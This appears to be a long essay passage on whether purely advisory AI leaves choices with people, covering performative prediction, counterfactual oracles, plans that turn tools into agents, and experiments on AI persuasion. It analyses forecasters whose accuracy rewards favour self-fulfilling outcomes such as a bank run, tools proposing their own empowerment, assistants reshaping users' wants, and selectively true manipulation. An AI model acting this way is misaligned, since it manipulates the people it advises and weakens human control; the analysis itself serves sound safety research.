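AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy and winning as its only aim. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players didn't know, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

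AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for concepts as directions in the space of these lists. To find one, they compared the positions that would follow from AlphaZero's chosen move with those that would follow from moves it had considered and rejected, then searched for a simple direction that separated the two groups.

Most directions found this way would be useless to a person, so the researchers applied two filters. To check that an idea could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play moves that applied the idea, trained it on example positions, and tested it on new ones. To check that an idea was new, they tested whether they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in games between strong human players.

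The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, or how much of it came from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

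The study partly answers Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue's pawn move. The grandmasters could learn a usable idea from a few well-chosen examples, without needing the whole tree of positions. Researchers also read the system's beliefs from the network, so the method doesn't require the system to report them honestly.

Extracting ideas from a goal-directed system still requires someone to build the system first and keep it under control while others study it. Chess also makes the ideas unusually easy to check. AlphaZero's results had already shown that there was something worth learning from it, and researchers could check the grandmasters' answers against those of a much stronger player. Researchers who extracted an idea about crime policy would have neither advantage. Benson-Tilsen's dilemma at least looks mild in the chess case, since the grandmasters learned some new ideas and presumably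 still wanted to win.

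## How answers alone can change the world

The third premise of the case for advisory AI is that informing people leaves the choice with them. But an adviser that never lies, has no goals and never tries to influence anyone can still change the world, because people act on what they learn, and some of what it forecasts depends on how they act.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their main example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts are also performative, because drivers avoid roads forecast to be busy. The monsoon forecast in Telangana was not performative in this sense, because it changed what farmers planted but not when the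 rain came.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats a model's predictions as changing the world whenever they concern people. That is probably too broad, since a forecast nobody acts on changes nothing, but the claim covers much of what people would ask an adviser about.

Let f(r) be the probability of an event after an adviser publishes r as its risk. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once published, so that f(r) = r. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty. At a fixed point, the forecaster still believes the number after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

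Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published risk of its failure is below 0.3, and the bank then fails with probability 0.05. If the published risk is 0.3 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Now suppose drivers on a mountain road ignore any published accident risk below 0.5, and an accident then happens with probability 0.9. If the published risk is 0.5 or more, they slow down and the probability falls to 0.1.

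| Published risk | Chance that the bank fails | Chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 90% |
| 49% | 90% | 90% |
| 51% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The bank has two fixed points, 5% and 90%, so an honest AI could publish either number but no other. No amount of evidence about the bank's loans can settle which one to publish, so the AI has to choose on some other basis. Each depositor remains free to stay or go, as the third premise requires, but the number the AI publishes largely decides whether the town keeps its bank.

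The road has no fixed point, because every number the adviser could publish is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. This happens because the accident risk jumps when the published risk reaches 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a fixed point always exists if the reaction is continuous. If the accident risk instead fell steadily from 90% to 10% as the published risk rose from 40% to 60%, publishing 50% would be accurate.

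It would also leave the road with a 50% chance of an accident, when publishing an exaggerated 90% would have cut the chance to 10%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. A warning that works may therefore look inaccurate afterwards.

### Why rewarding accuracy favours a predictable world

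So far, the adviser has no preference between its two true answers about the bank. Its developers could accidentally give it a preference if they rewarded it for accuracy judged after the event.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster honestly gives a probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p). This is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes certain or impossible, so a forecaster scores best in a predictable world.

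For the bank, the expected penalty is 0.0475 if the adviser publishes 5% and 0.09 if it publishes 90%, so the forecast that helps keep the bank open happens to score better. A weaker bank might have a 15% chance of failing with calm depositors and a 95% chance in a run. The expected penalty would then be 0.1275 for publishing 15% and 0.0475 for publishing 95%, so the best-scoring adviser would publish 95% and set off the run. It would do this with an accurate forecast and without anyone telling it to harm the bank.

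Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a yes-or-no question has several honest answers, the highest or the lowest always gets the best score on a standard accuracy measure. In their example of a bank run, depositors react smoothly and the honest answers, or fixed points, are 10%, 60% and 90%. An adviser seeking the best score would never choose 60%, and under the squared penalty 10% and 90% score equally well.

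The reward can also favour answers that are slightly false. Perdomo and colleagues work this out for a biased coin, and the same calculation applies to their example of a lender. Suppose a borrower has a 70% chance of default if the lender forecasts 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise that chance by 2 points because the lender charges more interest. A forecast of 75% is accurate, since the chance of default is then also 75%, and its expected penalty is 0.1875. If the lender forecasts 83% instead, the chance of default rises to nearly 77%. That forecast is more than 6 points too high, but its expected penalty is only about 0.183 because default has become easier to predict.

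This seems to be the usual case. For smooth reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but the stakes then vary enormously. Getting such forecasts from a human expert might require offering millions of dollars for accuracy around one probability and a few cents around another. With three or more possible outcomes, no score works for every reaction.

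Auditing the forecaster is another possibility. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who risks a fine for reporting anything other than the true probability. Larger fines bring the expert's report closer to the truth, but as long as accuracy also earns a reward, no fine makes it optimal to report the true probability unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Chan proposes paying the expert a flat fee and using the fine as the only incentive. That could work for a human forecaster, but as Chan says, it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The auditor also needs some idea of the true probability.

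Whether a real system would learn to exploit such a reward depends on how its developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score, revealed if training could teach the system that behaviour, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A forecaster that learns only from old records never sees the effects of its own forecasts, so the incentive can stay unrevealed. Developers who keep whichever version scores best in live use may reveal the incentive, which is why LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids the practice.

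The size of the problem also depends on how many people the adviser reaches. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning a pattern from steering people towards one, and describes a measure of how far a platform can steer its users. A prediction of a bank run has little effect if it comes from one depositor's uncle, but it is close to a public announcement if it comes from an adviser that most depositors consult.

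### Letting the number settle by itself

The simplest remedy is to keep correcting the forecast. The forecaster publishes a number, observes how often the event happens, and publishes that frequency next time. Because each new number only copies the last observed frequency, nothing rewards the forecaster for preferring one outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining settles on a fixed point if the score is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the world. Otherwise, it may never settle. On the mountain road, the forecaster would publish 90%, see accidents 10% of the time, publish 10%, see accidents 90% of the time, and repeat the cycle forever.

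With the bank, the forecast settles after one step, at a level that depends on the first forecast. If the first forecast is 25%, the next is 5% and stays there, and if the first is 35%, the next is 90%. The smooth bank run in the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues behaves the same way, but more slowly. A first forecast a little under 60% drifts down to 10%, and one a little over 60% drifts up to 90%. This method removes any preference for a predictable world, but it makes the bank's survival depend on an arbitrary first guess.

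### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a superintelligent system that would manipulate its users for a higher reward, a far worse adviser than the one considered here.

The system produces an answer, and then a random device determines what happens to it. Most of the time, the software shuts the system down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the system for accuracy. The system can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. It does best by honestly predicting what will happen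 if the answer stays hidden.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same thing with a causal diagram. In the diagram, no path leads from the actual state of the world to the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to change that state.

The design handles both examples well. If depositors stay calm when they hear nothing, the oracle's answer for the bank is 5%, and that stays true when people read it. If drivers who hear nothing take no extra care, its answer for the road is 90%. This warning leads drivers to slow down, and the risk falls to 10%.

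An AI trained only on hidden answers can be badly wrong when people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read the forecast. But a company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 once people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Every other company also beat its forecast by 30%, and more training on hidden answers can't reduce this error.

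The system also learns slowly. If the software hides one answer in 100, the system needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Each time an answer is hidden, people have to manage without it. They can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's forecast would then have to account for what people learned from the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world. People then always get their answers, though the forecasts are presumably only as good as that model.

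The questions must also have answers that a machine can check. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure. The software could not give the reward for a forecast of deaths in 2040 until that year.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. It protects the bank less than the first design does, because the people asking read its answer, and "yes, the bank will fail" could be on any reasonable list. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this design is least suited to questions where mentioning an unlikely event makes it likely.

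### Treating publication as an action

Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention in the world, like giving a patient a drug. Before releasing a number, the software around the predictor can have it estimate the chance of failure if the published figure were 5%, 20%, and so on. The software looks for fixed points, which are numbers that would still match the predictor's estimate after accounting for their release. LawZero uses this method to keep forecasts accurate for the people who read them, and openly chooses between fixed points when there are several.

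If it finds several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. That rule gives 5% for the bank. The choice happens outside the predictor and never feeds back into its training.

If the software finds no such number, it can publish the one that comes closest to coming true. For the road, that is 50%, which lowers the real risk to 10%, an error of 40 points. But 49.9% is almost as close, and publishing it would leave the risk at 90%. A tiny error in the software's estimate of how high the forecast must be before drivers pay attention could therefore cause the accident.

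LawZero's guardrail withholds risky answers. This works when giving no answer is safe, but not on the road, where giving no answer is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

For the road, a better answer would give two probabilities, 90% if people drive as usual and 10% if they slow down. Both stay true whatever the drivers do, and the drivers can choose which one applies. This approach is much less useful to the depositors. "5% if everyone stays calm, 90% if they don't" is also true, but each depositor needs to know what the others will do, and some will withdraw their money just to be safe.

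LawZero's approach requires knowing a lot about how people react to forecasts, and there is little data on that for events as rare as bank runs. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well lessons from these cases would apply to a real bank run.

Someone also has to write the rules. Almost everyone would prefer the bank to survive, but many forecasts have fixed points that suit different people. If a forecast of rising house prices and a forecast of flat prices would each come true, owners would want the first and renters the second. Whoever writes the rules settles this conflict of values. An audit can show which rule the software followed, but it can't get owners and renters to agree on one.

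One can question whether the whole system still only informs people. The predictor has no preferences, but the software around it picks an answer for the effect it will have. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable because people can inspect the rule. That seems right, and an open rule seems much better than a hidden preference for predictable worlds. But the depositors would have to know about the rule to realise that "90%" would have been just as true.

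### When the answer is a plan

People also ask advisers how to do things, and the answer is then a plan to change something in the world. Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even a system that only suggests plans will often suggest turning it into an agent.

When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using only the resources they have, one of those resources is the tool itself, which may be the most intelligent thing they own. The best plans use resources most effectively, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable.

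Although the title suggests ambition, the argument works just as well for a program that has no desires and only ranks plans by how well they would work. Armstrong adds that the plan need not be explicit. The plan might copy the tool's software into another system, or lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

Readers objected that a tool told to "do x and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop ends the tool's own calculation but doesn't limit the plan's effects. Another reader observed that someone who asks Google Maps for directions to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. That is true because Google Maps searches only through roads, so it can never recommend that the driver give it control of the car.

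The argument therefore applies to tools that search a very wide range of plans and can represent themselves as part of the world. Armstrong claimed only that it holds in a toy case, and said the real question was how far it generalises.

The main reply relies on Karnofsky's separation between scoring options and displaying them. The tool lists its highest-ranked plans and its reasons for them, without trying to word them persuasively, and people check the list before acting. If the top plan is to give the tool control, they can see that and move on to the next.

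### "How can cancer be cured?"

Suppose someone puts this question to a very capable tool, which ranks plans by their chance of producing a cure for one kind of cancer within ten years. With invented numbers, its list might look like this:

1. Give the tool a network of robotic laboratories and let it choose the experiments: 45%.
2. Have existing laboratories pool their data and follow a research programme that the tool has drawn up: 20%.
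3. Test 40 named combinations of existing drugs: 10%.

Armstrong's argument holds here, since the first plan turns the tool into an agent and offers by far the best chance of a cure. The reply also holds, because anyone can see what the plan involves and reject it. But rejecting it cuts the chance of a cure from 45% to 20%. People face a similar sacrifice with every ambitious question, and many will be tempted to give up less.

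A plan is harder to check when no single step reveals the problem. The second plan might have 300 steps, one of which installs scheduling software in every laboratory, and that software might in practice decide which experiments happen. Reviewers would have to understand the steps' combined effect as well as what each one does. They could ask a separate forecaster, of the kind LawZero proposes, questions such as "If we carried out this plan, would staff still be able to overrule the software in five years?" That would make part of the check an ordinary forecast, but someone would first have to work out which risk to ask about.

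Separating the plan from its presentation doesn't remove performative prediction either, because a plan's chance of success depends on money and staff, which depend on the published chance. Funders may support the second plan if the tool publishes a 20% chance and ignore it if the tool publishes 2%, and either forecast could then prove accurate.

A counterfactual oracle can't easily help, because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread plan can't cure anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle recommends alongside one picked at random from the same list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The comparison is fair if the recommendation stays secret. If it gets out, talented researchers may move to the recommended project, and the oracle would then score well by naming whichever project would gain most from being recommended.

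In the safest version of the question, which is much narrower, people would draw up a list of compounds themselves and ask how likely each one is to shrink a certain tumour in a trial of a certain size. No compound on the list could give anyone control, and publishing the answers wouldn't change the chemistry. This would be very useful, but people would still have to come up with the compounds and organise everything after the trial.

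Another plan, between the narrow question and the robotic laboratories, would pass most checks. The existing staff keep control of their laboratories and ask the tool each morning which experiment to run next. They can refuse any of its advice. But if the advice is good, they will have little reason to, and after a year the tool will have chosen nearly all the experiments, much as it would have under the first plan.

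## When informing becomes persuading

Laboratory staff who routinely follow an AI tool's advice can still refuse it. That freedom means less if the tool chooses its words to get a particular reaction, because the staff are then deciding from information selected to steer them. Whether informing people leaves the choice with them therefore depends on how an adviser selects what to tell them.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

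To persuade someone is to change what they believe or choose by telling them something. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* similarly defines persuasion as altering a person's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter, and the economist Emir Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing behaviour by providing information. By these definitions, informing people often persuades them. For example, the monsoon forecast in Telangana persuaded some farmers to invest more, and few people would object to that.

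An adviser moves from informing to persuading when it selects facts for the conclusion they will produce, rather than because they bear on the person's question, whichever answer they favour. A program can do this without any intention, for example by drafting a dozen replies and sending the one most likely to change the reader's mind.

Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement. A rough test is whether the person would object on learning how the adviser had chosen its words. Most patients wouldn't mind learning that a doctor had dwelt on one risk because it was the largest, but they would object if he had done so because he earned more from the alternative.

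Suppose a woman asks an adviser whether to have an operation on her knee. Ten good trials have compared the operation with exercise, and four favoured the operation. The adviser accurately describes only those four. She would object if she found out about the other six, so this is manipulation even though every sentence is true. Every adviser has to leave things out, so selection itself can't be the fault. "Four trials out of ten favoured the operation" also leaves out hundreds of pages, but she would have no complaint about it. Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two answers, because both are accurate.

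Now suppose the adviser tells her about a real patient who lost a leg to an infection after the same operation, an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 cases. This is harder to judge, because learning the rate may not undo the effect of the story. But a bare figure can mislead her too if she can't imagine what the infection would be like. The story seems fair if the adviser gives the rate with it and would just as readily have told her about a patient who can now walk without pain. If it only tells the frightening story, it is doing what it did with the four trials.

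### Advice that changes what a person wants

Asking whether a person would object to advice stops working as a test when the advice changes the person, because they might have objected beforehand and approve afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through several such cases. In one, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging good habits. It soothes Alice, and she goes on eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though at the start she might have been horrified by this outcome.

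Their model represents a person as moving between states of mind, each with its own scores for the AI's actions. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a believer who wants more. He would score the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores he gives at the time would convert him, because the total becomes positive at the third showing and keeps rising.

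Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes would prevent this, but it works badly in other cases. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his wishes, it will keep feeding him conspiracies and try to bring him back if he drifts away. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that scored everything by his original wish would push him to become a poet and keep pushing while he was miserable.

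Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which aims count and find that each one either encourages influence that people would reject or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious rule allows the AI to influence someone only if that person, in every state of mind the AI could bring about, would prefer the influence to the AI doing nothing. A maths tutor might well pass, but in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The researchers also point out that the influence can look welcome if the same scores are attached to a different story, so a formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish corruption from education.

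A person's earlier aims seem a better default for an adviser than their later ones. The adviser may have produced the later aims, which would make them poor evidence that the advice was good. The default can't be absolute, because people also change their minds for good reasons, often after learning something. But an adviser can tell people beforehand that a course of action tends to change what they want. Before deciding, Derek could hear that many people who take up poetry come to dislike the life. Such warnings work for changes that someone can foresee and describe, but much less well for a change that builds up over hundreds of conversations, none of which looks like a decision.

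Advice that changes aims also falls outside the case for advisory AI, which promises only instrumental knowledge.

### Steering a council with honest results

An adviser can steer people without changing their aims, lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate before a perfectly rational judge who knows how the prosecutor gathered the evidence. The same arithmetic applies to a town council.

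Suppose the council approves any project it thinks is at least 50% likely to be needed. Of every 100 proposed projects, 30 are needed. The council's adviser wants every project approved. Without further evidence, the council would rightly think each project 30% likely to be needed and would approve none.

The adviser designs a study that always comes out "needed" when a project is needed, and comes out "needed" 3 times in 7 when it isn't. The adviser tells the council this and reports every result faithfully. Out of 100 projects, the 30 needed ones come out "needed", and so do 30 of the other 70. When the council sees a "needed" result, it correctly concludes that the project is 50% likely to be needed, and approves it. It approves 60 projects, although it knows that only 30 of them are needed.

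The figure of 3 in 7 is the most that the adviser can get away with. If the study comes out "needed" for a share x of the unneeded projects, then the chance that a project with this result is really needed is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x),

which drops below one half as soon as x exceeds 3/7. A rational council's beliefs must average out to where they started. Here it ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, which averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this is the only constraint, so the adviser can otherwise spread the council's beliefs as he likes.

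The study also doesn't help the council, if the council considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. When it rejected everything, it was right about 70 projects in 100. With the study, it is right about the 40 it rejects and half of the 60 it approves, which is again 70. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the free evidence hasn't made the council worse off. But a straightforward study would have made the council right every time, and the adviser designed this one so that the council gains nothing.

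An AI adviser would have many chances to do something similar, since it often decides which records to search, which years to compare and how to measure need. Rules against lying and hiding results wouldn't prevent this. The council would need to choose the method itself or get the underlying data.

### When the adviser wants something slightly different

The council could at least check the study's design, but often there is only the adviser's word to go on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an adviser can convey in that situation to someone who knows that their goals differ.

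Suppose the right budget for a council's flood defences is somewhere between 0 and 1 million, with every figure equally likely. Only the council's adviser knows the right figure. The council wants to spend exactly that amount, but the adviser wants it to spend 0.1 million more. He can't simply state the figure and be believed, because the council knows that if it trusted him, he would say 0.5 million when the right figure was 0.4 million.

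He can still say "low" or "high". Let the dividing line be at s. On hearing "low", the council spends the average of the low range, s/2. On hearing "high", it spends (1 + s)/2. The two words are believable only if an adviser who finds that the truth is exactly s has no preference between them. His ideal budget, s + 0.1, must therefore lie midway between the two amounts:

s + 0.1 = (1 + 2s)/4, which gives s = 0.3.

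So the council spends 0.15 when it hears "low", which means below 0.3, and 0.65 when it hears "high", which means anything above that. A third word wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the adviser's bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would then add up to at least 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long.

When an adviser with bias b uses two words, the dividing line between them is at 0.5 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, and the adviser's words carry no information. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and 0.01 allows seven. Even a slight known bias therefore makes an adviser less useful, including to himself. This favours LawZero's aim of a predictor with no preferences, because an adviser known to have no bias could state the exact number.

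The council in this model knows exactly how biased its adviser is. A customer who doesn't know may accept the inflated figure, which is better for the adviser and worse for the customer.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments on political argument suggest that real people are easier to persuade than the councils in these models. In three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

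The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The simple instruction to persuade moved opinion by 8.3 points. The most effective instruction, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved it by 10.6. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At least in political conversation, a model that supplies many facts seems to be more of a worry than one that tells vivid stories.

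The models' claims were often inaccurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional human checkers, rated 81% of them as accurate overall. One version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% accuracy when instructed to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

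False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model told to produce many facts may run short of good ones.

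Lin and colleagues published a related study of voters in *Nature* in December 2025. Science News reports that brief chats with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, including in the run-up to the 2024 American presidential election. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect may differ in a real campaign. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between political sides even when told to be truthful.

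However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring also added very little in the British experiments, but conversation there was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The British sample was large enough to pick up differences that smaller studies would miss.

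### Changing minds with evidence

Persuasion can also leave people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers in conspiracy theories to describe their theory and the evidence for it. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their specific evidence. Others chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

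*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. The researchers had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Retraction Watch reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had already reproduced the result in two experiments. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20%.

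Later work applied the method to new conspiracy theories, when there is much less to say against them. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (New Atlas) describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by around 7 points out of 100, five to seven times as much as a fact sheet did. When little was known about the event, the chatbot mostly encouraged people to question their own evidence.

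People shouldn't object to learning how these chatbots worked, since the chatbots gave them accurate evidence on a question they had raised themselves. But the same method can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it, and measured the change in belief on a 100-point scale.

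| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The model that argued for the theory was about as persuasive as the one that argued against it, unless it was told to be accurate. Participants also rated the model arguing for the theory as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. The truth did have some advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

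The bottom row shows the four knee trials again. About nine in ten of the participants' theories were false, and the model made few false claims, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. Some of that increase may have come from the remaining false claims, and the rest presumably came from true facts the model selected because they supported one side.

### How long it lasts, and whether people act

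The effect of a single conversation tends to fade. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI models by 4.6 points more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. The effect of the human persuaders as a whole had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

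The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they felt a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Similarly, people in the British medical trial could hardly pick out the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

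Getting people to act seems to work differently. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

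The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Combining every strategy raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

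Some of those supporters may have meant to sign and never done so, like the households that mean to stop watering their lawns and don't. An AI that helped them plan when and how to sign was arguably helping them overcome weakness of will. Another strategy was to get people to agree to something small and build up from there. More people would probably object to that if they saw it written down, but a signature doesn't show which strategy led to it.

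The 2026 study with the debaters also tested donations. People who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. All these participants were paid to have the conversations, and the actions required little of them. The effect of talking to the same persuasive adviser every day remains unknown.

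### Competing advisers

The council could hire a second adviser who wants every project rejected. As long as the council is in any doubt, whichever adviser is losing has a reason to commission one more study, which might tip the decision. If studies cost nothing, the advisers will keep commissioning them until the council is certain. Two advisers who both want approval would not have this effect, so competition between products whose makers share an interest gives little protection.

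No experiment discussed here set two equally capable persuaders against each other. The nearest evidence is from the 2026 conspiracy study. After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. With the jailbroken model, belief fell by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the second AI had two advantages, because it spoke last and the researchers had told participants that the first was dishonest.

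Competition also depends on both sides having comparable advisers. In the debaters' study, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average, so a person who hears an AI on one side and a human on the other isn't getting a balanced debate. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone had the same AI, its makers could decide which positions it would argue for. People would also need time to hear both sides.

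### Disclosure

Disclosure fails in the council example because the adviser has already disclosed everything. Knowing the study's design helps only if the council can bind itself to a stricter rule. If it would approve only projects at least 80% likely to be needed, the adviser would have to design a study that came out "needed" for at most 7.5 of the 70 unneeded projects, and the council would be right 92.5 times in 100. The rule has to be binding because a council that thought a project was 60% likely to be needed would be tempted to approve it.

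Ordinary labels don't seem to make AI much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the debaters' study, cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect, and Lin and colleagues persuaded voters who knew what the AI was trying to do. Telling people about a bias is more promising. In Crawford and Sobel's model, knowing the bias lets the listener discount the advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which some participants were led to see ChatGPT as politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, but ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, under instructions not to fabricate evidence, so the warning weakened a correction.

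### Training without a reward for changing minds

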